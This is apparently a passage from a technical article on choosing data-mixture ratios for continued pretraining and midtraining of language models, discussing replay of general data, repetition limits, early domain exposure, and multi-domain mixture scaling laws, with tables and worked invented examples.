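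They argue that such low shares matter little in practice, but their own example leaves only 7.6% for general data. The prediction held for a run of 10 billion tokens. With the same ratio in a run ten times as long, the general loss might rise where the law predicts a fall.

The law's fit also depends heavily on the starting values used in fitting, and it was worse for medicine, the one domain in Chinese. So that others would not have to refit the law, Que and colleagues added a term for how easily a model learns a domain, which they estimated from the domain's early loss and how quickly that loss falls. Fitted on four domains and tested on the other two, this version accounted for only 86% of the variation in domain loss.

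### Why one answer is a third and the other is nine tenths

The finance runs and the chemistry example differ in almost every respect.

| | Finance runs | Chemistry example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained for the study, 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters |
| Length of run | 20 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| Learning rate | Constant | Falling along a cosine curve |
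| Allowed rise in general loss | 0.05 | 3%, or 0.086 |
| Must general loss have peaked? | Yes | No |
| Highest share of domain data | 29.8% to 47.8% | 92.4% |

The requirement that general loss has peaked affects the result most. If Gu and colleagues had dropped it and kept only the tolerance of 0.05, the maximum finance share would have been above 75% for all four of their models. For the smallest model it would have been below 100%, because general loss rose by 0.032 at 75% finance and by 0.149 at 100%. With the allowance of 0.086 from the chemistry example, the 1.6-billion-parameter model could have trained on finance alone, since its general loss rose by only 0.077 without replay.

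Under a stricter limit of 0.05, the chemistry run would have failed at 92.4%, and the best ratio would have been lower. Requiring the loss to rise and then fall within the run might have lowered the ratio much further, but the D-CPT law can't describe that pattern, so it can't be used to test for it.

The effects of the remaining differences can't be separated because so many things changed at once. The Qwen models had probably trained on far more text than the models in the finance runs, and chemistry may be closer to their original data than finance was to the finance models' data. The 3% limit was only an illustration, and Que and colleagues leave the real threshold to be set by practical needs.

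Before applying a reported safe share of domain data, such as 30% or 90%, to another model, a developer therefore needs to know how large a rise in general loss the researchers allowed, which text they measured it on, and whether the loss was still rising when the run stopped.

Wang and colleagues suggest another way to state the preference. They assign weights that add up to 1 to the general loss and the domain loss, then choose the mixture ratio that minimises the weighted sum of the changes in the two losses. They argue that if training started from scratch, the best share of general data would equal the weight on general loss. A pretrained model has already learned from general data, so its best share differs from that weight. Weights make the developer's priorities explicit, but unlike a tolerance, they set no limit on harm, so a large enough gain in the domain can justify any decline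 elsewhere.

### What later work changes

The general loss may never come down, however long the run. Gu and colleagues speculate that with unlimited tokens and computing power, the critical ratio would approach 100%, because the general loss would eventually peak and then fall in every run. Wang and colleagues instead describe three possible patterns: the general loss can rise throughout, rise and then fall only part of the way back to its starting value, or rise and then fall below that value.

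They explain the patterns by comparing the continued model with a hypothetical one trained from scratch on the new mixture alone. The continued model's general loss moves towards the level where the hypothetical model's would eventually settle. If the starting model's general loss is already below that level, further training on the mixture will not return the loss to where it started. This is most likely when the starting model is well trained or the new text is very different from the old. Most models used for continued pretraining today are well trained, so a longer run is an unreliable way to make a high ratio safe.

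The learning rate also affects the ratio. Wang and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that a higher peak learning rate lowers the domain loss faster but raises the general loss. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes a set-up much like the finance runs, with a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens and continued for 21 billion. With the number of mathematics tokens fixed, switching only the learning-rate schedule changed which mixture gave the lowest loss on mathematics. That result concerns the new domain more than the old one, but it's a good reason not to combine a ratio fitted under a constant learning rate with a decaying schedule.

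Developers still set the learning rate for continued pretraining mostly by trial and error, according to *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026), which proposes predicting it from how much training the starting model has already had.

Both 2024 laws leave out that earlier training. Liew and Kato showed that a heavily pretrained model gains less from each additional token of code or mathematics, so a formula fitted to one starting model may not suit the same architecture after longer pretraining. They also report that a formula they attribute to Que and colleagues fits their data poorly, with errors more than ten times those of their own formula. But the formula they tested adds the tokens of the two stages together, while the D-CPT law omits the first stage's tokens, so the comparison doesn't test the D-CPT law itself. Their result is still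 a fair criticism of leaving out the model's history.

The choice of new text can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that legal documents moved the loss curve more sharply than a broader collection of knowledge-rich web text. A new language can do far more damage. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the final loss on the original web pages after models trained on them continued on French and then German. In a 99-million-parameter model, this loss was 4.70 without replay, 4.03 with 25% replay and 3.60 with 50%. In a 560-million-parameter model, 25% replay lowered it from 4.20 to 3.53.

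Raising replay from 25% to 50% still lowered the loss on web pages by 0.43 in the smaller model. In the smallest finance model, the same increase in general data lowered the final general loss by only 0.015. The two sets of models aren't directly comparable, but adapting a model to a new language seems to require much more general data than adapting it to a new subject in languages it already knows.

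### What neither law measures

Neither group tested its ratios on benchmarks, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation. A tolerance of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing how many points it would take off a general-knowledge test score, and loss is too loosely related to benchmark scores to convert one to the other reliably. Developers who use either formula still have to run benchmarks on the finished model.

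Both laws also use a single loss for all general data. About 20% of the general data in the finance study was code. If the held-out text had the same proportions, an average rise in loss of 0.01 could mean a rise of 0.01 on everything, or a rise of 0.05 on code and none on Chinese or English. The training sequences were also short, at 4,096 tokens in the finance runs and 2,048 in the chemistry example, so neither study would have revealed a collapse on long documents like the one in Granite-3.3.

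Developers who continue training an open-weight model often don't know what data it was originally trained on. Wang and colleagues used a public web crawl as a stand-in for the unknown pretraining data of Llama 3.2 1B, and their formula predicted the loss on that stand-in well. But low loss on ordinary web pages doesn't show that a model has kept its skills in code or mathematics, which the original data may have included and which developers usually want to preserve.

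The largest model in either study had 14 billion parameters, and it was used in only one test, which kept the mixture at half law and half general data. Each run also added only one new domain. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture had 24 sources, and neither formula can include more than two.

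## Can mixing help the new domain too, and does timing matter?

Mixing in general data can lower the loss on the new domain as well as on the old ones, mostly when developers have too little domain text to train on without repeating it many times. Timing matters too, since models forget domain data less readily later if their original pretraining included a little of it. The learning-rate schedule can matter more than the mixture. But most of this evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, and a developer who starts from someone else's finished model can use only part of it.

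### General data and a scarce domain

In Que and colleagues' chemistry runs, a higher share of chemistry text always lowered the chemistry loss. That makes sense as long as there is always new chemistry text to train on. A developer with little domain text has to repeat it, and after enough repeats the model overfits. It memorises the particular texts, and its loss on held-out text from the same domain starts to rise.

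Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested whether general data helps in this situation. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. The general data was C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the target domains were FineMath (mathematical web pages), StarCoder (code) and Flan (instructions with answers). In the baseline, the model trained on C4 first and then on the target text alone, repeated up to 64 times, the most the models tolerated before overfitting.

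The researchers then mixed C4 into the second stage and shortened the first stage by the same amount. At 64 repeats, the target text fills about 256 million tokens, so a replay share of one half doubles the second stage to 512 million. A model with replay therefore saw the same numbers of general and target tokens as a model without it, but in a different order.

They expressed each improvement as an amount of data, using a curve fitted to reference runs that predicts the loss for any number of target tokens. A gain of 1.5 means that training without the improvement would need 1.5 times as much target text to reach the same loss. Some replay gave the lowest target loss in all three domains, with gains of 1.87 for Flan, 1.49 for FineMath and 1.09 for StarCoder. With replay, 4 million tokens of Flan gave the loss expected from about 7.5 million without it.

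In a second set of runs, Kotha and Liang used a better learning-rate schedule. They kept the rate high for most of the run and lowered it quickly over the last tenth, where they placed the target text, instead of letting it decay to zero and then restarting it for that text.

| Change | Flan | FineMath | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better schedule, compared with the ordinary baseline | 2.77 | 6.37 | 9.92 |
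| Replay, compared with the better schedule alone | 2.06 | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| Replay and some target text in the first stage, compared with the better schedule alone | 4.80 | 2.49 | 1.53 |

The schedule mattered more than replay in every domain, and for code it helped as much as having nearly ten times the data. Adding replay to the schedule helped further. But when three quarters of the target text moved into the first stage, replay stopped helping and sometimes raised the loss. Kotha and Liang conclude that replay is most useful for domains that are rare in pretraining. Their comparison between domains doesn't fit that rule neatly, because code gained the least from replay even though C4's filters remove code.

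### Why would general text help?

Kotha and Liang offer two hypotheses. The first concerns a jump in the loss during the first few steps on the target text, before the loss falls below its starting value. Replaying general text makes the change of data less abrupt, which may shrink the jump. It also lengthens the second stage, so the model has more steps to recover.

The second is overfitting. They illustrated it with a linear model with 400 unknowns, fitted first to plentiful general points and then to a few noisy target points. With fewer target points than unknowns, the model fitted the noise, and replaying general points in the second fit reduced the error. But directly penalizing movement away from the first solution worked much better than replay. In the language models, the nearest equivalent to that penalty is weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, and it barely helped.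 So the toy model shows that replay can reduce overfitting, but not that this is why replay worked in the real runs.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also treats general data as a penalty, since the general loss in the training objective discourages the model from drifting away from what it learned earlier. It reports that as little as 1% of pretraining data prevented forgetting, far below the 52 to 70% in the finance runs. But fine-tuning on a small dataset usually stops once the held-out loss begins to rise, which gives the model less time to drift, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to a run of tens of billions of tokens.

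Kotha and Liang also tested replay on finished 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta has not released its pretraining data, so they replayed a public corpus instead. Replay raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%, or about ten of its 500 questions. In a second experiment, they trained a model to navigate websites from recorded human sessions. Its accuracy without replay was 32.86%, and mixing in general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%. Replaying sessions from another web-navigation dataset helped less.

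Unlike the small-model experiments, these runs didn't keep the total number of steps fixed, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Five billion tokens of music

Que and colleagues used the D-CPT law on a similar problem. They limited the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5 billion tokens of music written in text notation and asked what share of music in the mixture would give the lowest music loss. The law predicted 73.2%. A smaller share has two opposing effects on the predicted loss. It raises the loss by diluting the music, but it also lowers the loss by making the run longer, since the amount of music is fixed.

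The measured loss was lowest at the predicted ratio, where it was 0.7309, compared with a predicted loss of 0.7328. The total number of tokens is 5 billion divided by the ratio, so a lower ratio means more tokens.

| Share of music | Total tokens | General tokens | Music loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0 billion | 20.0 billion | 0.7486 |
| 33% | 15.2 billion | 10.2 billion | 0.7495 |
| 50% | 10.0 billion | 5.0 billion | 0.7448 |
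| 67% | 7.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7402 |
| 73.2% | 6.8 billion | 1.8 billion | 0.7309 |
| 80% | 6.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.7398 |

The run with 20% music used more than three and a half times as much compute as the best run and ended with a higher music loss. General data beyond a couple of billion tokens increased both the compute used and the music loss.

The example is weaker evidence that general data helps music. The published comparison stops at 80% music, so it has no run on music alone. The exact optimum is also uncertain, because the measured loss fell by 0.008 between 71% and 73.2%. That is nearly half the gap between the best and worst runs, and it looks more like chance variation than a real effect of two percentage points. The comparison also did not test overfitting, since the 5 billion tokens were an imposed limit on a domain with ample text.

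### How often can a run repeat its domain data?

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied repetition directly in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other target text with effectively unlimited general text. They trained every model from scratch and kept its mixture fixed throughout.

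If *h* is the share of target data, the number of repetitions is

$$r = \frac{h \, D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where *D*total is the token budget and *D*target is the number of distinct target tokens. A common rule, based on models that repeat their whole corpus, is to stop at about four passes. In the mixtures, the target loss was lowest at up to 15 to 20 passes, because the general data kept supplying fresh text.

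The best number of repetitions rose with the length of the run and fell with the size of the target dataset, so the best share of target data is hard to carry over from one run to another. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. But the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 repetitions. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

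To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues first discount repeated text. The target data counts as

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}} \left[ 1 + r_1 \left( 1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1} \right) \right]$$

tokens, where *r*₁ is a fitted constant that controls how fast repeats lose their value. If *r*₁ were 10, five passes would be worth 4.3 passes of fresh text, twenty would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. The target loss then depends on the total effective data:

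$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h) \, D_{\text{total}} + \tau D_T, \qquad L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

The constant τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one, and γ sets a penalty on large target shares. *E*, *A* and α are also fitted. A longer version of the formula also includes model size.

At a fixed share, effective data never shrinks as the run gets longer, so the formula never predicts a rising loss, but the loss did rise in the overfitted runs. The formula is therefore better for choosing between shares at a given budget than for predicting when a run will start to overfit.

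Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of each training run and used it to choose a share for the second half. They compared it with three simpler formulas by how many tokens each one wasted. A waste of 26% means that the best possible shares would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer tokens than the recommended share.

| Formula | Median waste | Average waste | Waste exceeded in one case in ten |
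|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition-aware mixture law | 26% | 34% | 76% |
| Gradually reduces the benefit of repeated data | 31% | 41% | 95% |
| Treats general and target data alike | 47% | 59% | 98% |
| Treats repeated tokens as fresh | 88% | 73% | 99% |

Ignoring repetition is clearly a bad idea, but the new law beats the best of the simpler formulas by only 5 points at the median, and following its recommendations is sometimes very wasteful. When the researchers fitted the longer version on smaller models and applied it to a larger one, the median waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German. For French and Swahili, it was at least 94%, which they attribute to the narrow range of shares they had tested at that size.

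Developers can also relax their definition of the domain. In one experiment, the target was high-quality web text, and the best 1% of documents came to 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, using a larger set from the 90th to the 99th percentile gave a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. When Sedova and colleagues cut the sets to equal size, the highest-quality set did best, so the larger set's advantage came from having more text.

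None of these runs optimised the general domain. As the German dataset grew from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the smallest model's average on German benchmarks rose from 37.2 to 38.6, while its English average fell from 43.7 to 39.7.

### When domain data is plentiful

With about 60 billion German tokens and no repetition, a higher share of German always gave a lower German loss. For these models, general data helped German only when German data was scarce.

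Liu and colleagues found that general data could also help in midtraining, where the data changes partway through a run. For code and mathematics, the domains furthest from ordinary web text, keeping some general data in the mixture led to better domain performance and less forgetting than switching to specialised data alone. Sedova and colleagues kept the mixture constant, so their models never faced an abrupt change. If part of the benefit of replay comes from making that change less abrupt, as Kotha and Liang suspect, the two results are compatible, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

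Liu and colleagues also varied code's share of the mixture and when it entered the run. High shares worked well when code was added early, but later starts needed lower shares. So a ratio that is safe for a developer who plans all of pretraining may be too high for one who adds a new domain at the end.

### A little domain data in the original pretraining

Including a skill's data in pretraining can also make the skill harder to lose later. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages: pretraining on web pages, training on a new skill, and training on other data, which caused forgetting. In the main example, they pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, then trained it on music notation, then on 200 million tokens of chemistry text. For some models, pretraining also included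 one pass through part or all of the music data. The music sets had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, at most about 3% of pretraining.

After the second stage, the models had nearly the same loss on music regardless of how much music they had been trained on early, because each had trained until its loss stopped improving. But after the chemistry stage, the models that had been trained on more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested only after the second stage would have missed this benefit.

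These models saw more music in total, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every model saw the music exactly once, split in different proportions between pretraining and the second stage. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the lowest music loss at the end of that stage, but moving some into pretraining gave a lower music loss after the later training on chemistry. They write that the best split is between the two extremes, but also that retention kept improving as the share in pretraining grew, so the optimum is unclear.

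Across four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data, the early data improved the best available trade-offs between the added skill, the general loss and the new task. The same pattern held in a model with 1 billion parameters. Using replay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) in the second stage gave further gains. The researchers suggest that early exposure lets the model store a skill in more specialised features, which later training is less likely to disturb.

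*Mix Early, Forget Less* (ICLR 2026) reaches the same conclusion with domain data making up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture. It reports substantially less forgetting for the same amount of new learning, for both specialised domains and instruction tuning. Its design and findings are so close to those of Feng and colleagues that it is safer not to treat the two as independent evidence.

Feng and colleagues measured only loss, so their results show that early data makes a skill more durable in small models, but not how many benchmark points it would preserve in a large one.

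### Midtraining from three starting points

To find out when midtraining should start, Runwal and colleagues applied the same mixture of mathematics, code and science to the 3-billion-parameter Granite-4 Micro at three points: in the later part of pretraining, at the end of ordinary pretraining, and after a further stage that taught the model to handle long documents.

| Test after midtraining | Late pretraining | End of pretraining | After long-document training |
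|---|---|---|---|
| Older general average | 63.30 | 62.84 | 62.91 |
| Newer general average | 19.44 | 20.85 | 20.53 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 7.05 | 7.89 | 10.39 |
| Code (Codeforces) | 8.61 | 7.95 | 6.18 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 19.53 | 17.85 | 25.93 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.38 | 10.00 | 23.59 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 16.09 | 14.06 | 20.94 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 65.88 | 61.70 | 77.44 |

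The last starting point gave the best scores on five of the eight tests, including all three in mathematics. The strongest evidence is from MATH500, where the 11.6-point gap over late pretraining is about 58 of the 500 problems. The AIME score rose from 9.38 to 23.59, but an AIME exam has only 30 problems, so that is about four more solved.

The results don't show a steady benefit from waiting. Starting at the end of pretraining was worse than starting earlier on five of the eight tests, and Codeforces scores fell with each later start. Runwal and colleagues call the finding preliminary because it comes from one model. They also note that the model may have been better after the long-document stage, in which case the comparison partly measures the quality of the starting model.

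The comparison doesn't test long documents either, so it doesn't rule out that a late start damaged the model's newly acquired ability to handle them, as midtraining did in Granite-3.3.

### Domain data during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes after midtraining. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Training this way also changes what the model can do outside the trained task. Zanette et al. treat the model's answers as one more source in the mixture, so a run can combine them with ordinary text.

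They pretrained and midtrained a 0.76-billion-parameter model, then gave it reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. During that stage they drew 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5% of the tokens from a 240-million-token corpus with the same composition as the midtraining data. For comparison, a staged run used that corpus for more midtraining before reinforcement learning.

Every mixture that included midtraining data lowered the held-out loss on midtraining text below its starting value, while the staged run raised it. Accuracy on a science test also generally improved. Mathematics accuracy fell very slightly as the share of midtraining data grew, but the largest shares had the highest coverage (the proportion of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts). Coding accuracy fell with more midtraining data, even though the data included code.

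The timing of the 0.5% mattered too, though no schedule was best on every measure. When the extra data tapered off to nothing halfway through the run, coding accuracy recovered and the science gains remained, but held-out loss improved less.

The researchers then trained the models on coding problems, with no midtraining data in the mixture. All the models that had mixed in 0.5 to 5% started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model but finished with higher accuracy. The 5% model did best on both accuracy and coverage. As in the music experiment, the benefit of the earlier mixture became clear only after the next stage of training.

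Another experiment began the mixing during pretraining, using a 124-million-parameter model, 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles. Mixing the puzzles into the last part of pretraining left the loss on general text about the same as without them. Even the staged model that retained the most forgot more than the mixed models. One staged model was better at the simpler puzzles before reinforcement learning, but the best mixed models overtook it afterwards. The staged approach still gave better accuracy at intermediate computing budgets.

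These models are small, and most runs trained on one reinforcement-learning task at a time. Adding general pretraining text as well lowered the loss on general text but reduced puzzle accuracy in most comparisons, so replay involves a trade-off at this stage too.

### What a developer can change in someone else's model

Developers can always use replay in the continued run, substituting a public corpus if the original one is secret. But they then have to either train on more tokens in total or use less domain text. If the number of domain tokens is fixed, a replay share of 25% makes the run a third longer. Developers can also choose the number of repeats, but the figure of 15 to 20 comes from models trained from scratch, and a model that is already pretrained may overfit after fewer or more repeats.

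Adding domain data to the original pretraining requires training a new model. Kotha and Liang found that replay alone captured all of the available gain in data efficiency for code, 67% for mathematics and 46% for instructions, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer who adds domain data only after pretraining may therefore not lose much on the new domain, at least for code. The comparison doesn't account for resistance to later forgetting.

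The better learning-rate schedule requires a checkpoint from before the final decay, preferably with the optimiser's running averages. Kotha and Liang ask model developers to publish both. Most models are released only in their final form, but some open projects also release intermediate checkpoints, which let developers choose where to begin midtraining. With most other open models, midtraining has to start after the long-document stage.

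Anyone who runs reinforcement learning can mix text into it if they have suitable midtraining data. A developer whose customers will train the model further could also treat the continued pretraining run as the early stage and include a little of the data for a later skill. Feng and colleagues added their early data during the original pretraining, so it is an open question whether adding it during a continued run would protect the skill equally well.

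## Why can the ratios not be set one domain at a time?

The shares in a mixture must add up to 100%, and domains affect one another's losses, so the best share for one domain depends on what else is in the run. The 2024 formulas for a safe mixture ratio cover one new domain at a time. A developer adding mathematics, code and finance might calculate a safe ratio of 40% for each, but together they would need 120% of the tokens. Scaling all three down would make them fit and leave room for general data, but the best proportions between them can still change when one domain helps or harms another.

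### An invented example with three domains

Suppose developers are mixing web pages, mathematics and code, with shares *w*, *m* and *c*, and want the lowest sum of the losses on the three domains. In this invented example, the loss on each domain is −ln of its effective share, which is its own share plus what it gains from the other domains, or minus what it loses to them.

If the domains don't affect one another, the sum is −ln *w* − ln *m* − ln *c*. Adding a little web text lowers the sum at a rate of 1/*w*, and the rates for mathematics and code are 1/*m* and 1/*c*. The three rates are equal in the best mixture, because otherwise the developers could lower the sum by moving tokens to the domain with the highest rate. Each domain therefore gets a third of the tokens.

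Now suppose that code helps with mathematics, so that each code token counts as a quarter of a mathematics token. The mathematics loss becomes −ln(*m* + *c*/4), and extra code lowers both the code and mathematics losses. Setting the rates equal again gives 33.3% web pages, 22.2% mathematics and 44.4% code. Mathematics has lost a third of its tokens, but its effective share is still 33.3% because code supplies the other 11.1 points.

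Finally, suppose that code also harms web text, subtracting a tenth of its own share from the effective share of web pages. The developers now minimise

$$-\ln\left(w - \frac{c}{10}\right) - \ln\left(m + \frac{c}{4}\right) - \ln c$$

| How code affects the others | Web pages | Mathematics | Code | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.296 |
| Helps mathematics | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 3.008 |
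| Helps mathematics, harms web pages | 37.3% | 23.5% | 39.2% | 3.133 |

All three shares change between the last two rows. Code gets fewer tokens because it now harms performance on web pages, and web pages need more tokens to make up for that harm. Mathematics also gets more, even though nothing about mathematics has changed, because there is less code to help it.

### The cost of tuning in sequence

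Developers often don't have all their data at the start. Suppose they tune the shares of web pages and code first, settle on half each, and get the mathematics data later. To save work, they keep web pages and code equal and choose only the share of mathematics. If code helps mathematics and harms nothing, their best mixture is 23.8% mathematics and 38.1% each of web pages and code. The sum of losses is then 3.029, compared with 3.008 when they tune all three shares together.

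That penalty is small. Equal thirds would give 3.073, so tuning in sequence captures about two thirds of the possible improvement. The error comes from the frozen ratio of web pages to code, which should now be about 43 to 57 because code has gained a second use since the developers set it.

In this example, tuning the ratios in sequence carries no penalty if there is no transfer between domains. Adding mathematics to an equal mixture of web pages and code then gives the best mixture, a third of each. The penalty grows quickly as transfer increases. If each code token counted as half a mathematics token, the penalty would rise from 0.021 to 0.118, and the best mixture would contain no mathematical text.

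### When can developers keep their old ratios?

Chen and colleagues studied this problem in *Olmix* because the Olmo developers kept adding, removing, splitting and rewriting datasets. Each change could outdate the old mixture, and recalculating it from scratch means training a new set of small test models, whose number grows in proportion to the number of domains.

The developers use a shortcut called mixture reuse. They freeze the ratios between the domains that haven't changed and treat them as a single domain. Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developers add a fourth. They test only mixtures of the old block and the new domain. If the best split is 40% old and 60% new, the full mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Removing a domain takes no new runs. If they remove the first of the three domains, the other two keep their ratio and get 33% and 67%.

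To show when this is safe, Chen and colleagues proved two limits on the damage:

$$F_{\text{reuse}} - F_{\text{best}} \le C_1 \, \kappa \, \lVert \tilde{p} - q^* \rVert, \qquad \lVert \tilde{p} - q^* \rVert \le C_2 \, \kappa \, (1 - \rho^*)$$

*F* is the average loss on the benchmark answers, measured for both the reused ratios and the best mixture. *p̃* lists the old ratios between the frozen domains, and *q*\* lists their ratios in the new best mixture. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. The second limit applies when developers add domains, and ρ\* is the old domains' total share of the best mixture. If the new data should get only a small share, because it is scarce or not very useful, 1 − ρ\* is small and the old ratios are still nearly right.

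The remaining term, κ, measures coupling:

$$\kappa = \lVert (1 + \alpha_{\text{old}} + \alpha_{\text{new}}) \odot \alpha_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

Each α is a list with one number per benchmark task, giving how strongly that group of domains affects the task, and ⊙ multiplies two lists task by task. Suppose there are two tasks and the old domains affect only the first, with a strength of 1. If the new domains affect only the second task, also with a strength of 1, κ is 2. If they affect the first task instead, κ is 3. Coupling is therefore larger when old and new data affect the same tasks, but it isn't zero when they affect different ones. The real penalty can be much smaller than the limits.

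Chen and colleagues tested the idea by adding code in 15 programming languages to web pages sorted into 24 topics. Software development was the only web topic that then needed a very different weight, which makes sense because web pages about programming and files of code both help on coding tests. When the researchers recalculated that topic's weight along with the weights of the new code, the coupling term and the penalty for keeping the other old ratios both fell far more than when they did the same for any other topic.

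They then imitated the development of a real model by making five changes that took the mixture from 24 domains to 64. They added the code, then added six more sources such as Wikipedia and mathematical web pages, rewrote a set of scientific PDFs, removed one source, and split the PDFs by topic. They judged each method by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table shows improvements over a mixture in which each domain's share is proportional to its size.

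| Method | Small test runs | Improvement in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate everything, many runs | 832 | 12.2% |
| Recalculate everything, fewest possible runs | 267 | 10.8% |
| Keep all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most ratios, recalculate the coupled ones | 272 | 12.0% |

Keeping the unaffected ratios gave 95% of the improvement from recalculating every ratio, with 74% fewer test runs. It also beat recalculating everything with a similar number of runs, probably because there were fewer shares to estimate. When the researchers planned for a final run of 6 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, their cap on repeating data left less freedom to change the mixture, and the gap narrowed to a 6.94% improvement with reuse against 6.97% with full recalculation.

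The method still requires judgment, because Chen and colleagues have no general procedure for deciding which old domains to recalculate. The link between programming pages and code is unusually easy to guess. They also trained every model from scratch. In a continued run, some of the general data is there to prevent forgetting, and nobody has tested whether old ratios can be reused as safely then.

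### Laws that include the other domains

A different approach is to put every domain's share into the formula for each loss. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, propose

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *h*ᵢ is the share of domain *i*, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each loss that the developer wants to predict. The formula for mathematics loss therefore has its own constant for code, which plays the same part as the quarter in the invented example. As long as the constants are positive, a domain can lower another's loss or leave it alone, but it can do harm only by taking up tokens.

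In this simple formula, the mixture and the size of the run are in separate terms, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. Shukor and colleagues also tried a joint version, in which *A* and *B* depend on the shares and the best mixture can change as the model grows. They fitted both versions to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven domains, then used them to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error was 1.39% for the simple version and 1.30% for the joint one. The simple version was more accurate on five of the seven domains, but was off by 4.45% on Wikipedia.

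They then used the simple version to choose two mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models. One minimised the average loss over the training domains, and the other minimised the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not in either mixture.

| Mixture | General knowledge (MMLU) | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | School science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on OpenHermes | 37 | 67 | 40 |
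| Lowest average loss on the training domains | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| The dataset's usual proportions | 25 | 51 | 43 |

The choice of target changed MMLU scores by 5 points, so a developer has to decide what to optimise before the formula can help. Even then, the usual proportions were best on school science. The researchers needed runs with about 10 mixtures to fit the formula for four domains and about 20 for six or eight. They say they did not study continual pretraining, and they assumed that no domain runs out of text.

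### Competition for capacity

The formula of Shukor and colleagues describes how domains affect one another without explaining why. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation based on limited capacity. They assume that all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has rare skills of its own. A model has room for only so many skills, and training fills that room with the ones that lower the total loss most. They predict the loss on domain *i* as

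$$L_i \approx c_i \, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the capacity that goes to domain *i*, and it depends on every domain's share. The second term depends only on the number of tokens from domain *i*, and the remaining letters are constants.

Another invented example shows how this produces interference. A run has 80 billion tokens of web pages and 20 billion of code, and *b* and *c* are 1 for both domains. If the shared skills take up little room, capacity divides in proportion to the square roots of the shares, so web pages get two thirds. Now 60 billion tokens of code are added. The model still trains on 80 billion tokens of web pages, but the two domains have equal shares, so web pages get only half of the capacity. The part of the web loss that comes from unlearned skills rises by a third. Adding more tokens would not fix this unless it raised the share of web pages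 in the mixture.

If competition for capacity were the only effect, the best share for each domain would equal the developer's priority for it, because training minimises the sum of the losses weighted by their shares. Wang and colleagues argued the same for models trained from scratch. Dai and Zheng's second term changes this result. Some domains need more examples than others before the model learns them reliably, so the best mixture gives those domains shares larger than their priorities.

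Their formula predicted the losses of 1-billion-parameter models on 17 domains with an average error of 1.53%, against 2.21% for the law of Shukor and colleagues. Without its second term, the formula's error was 2.06%. The full formula has 85 constants for the 17 domains instead of 595, because it needs none for individual pairs of domains.

The best mixture also changed with scale. Dai and Zheng fitted the formula to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 700 million. In the larger model, that mixture gave a lower loss than the mixture that was best for the smaller models. Ratios copied from a much smaller model may therefore be wrong even if the domains are identical.

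The good fit is indirect evidence for the capacity explanation, since other mechanisms could produce similar curves. The formula also treats each domain's rare skills as separate, so it can't represent the kind of transfer in the three-domain example, where training on code improves a model's mathematics. Dai and Zheng found that its predictions hold up on artificial data when as many as 40% of the rare skills overlap, but they say closely related domains need more work.

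### Do particular pairs help each other?

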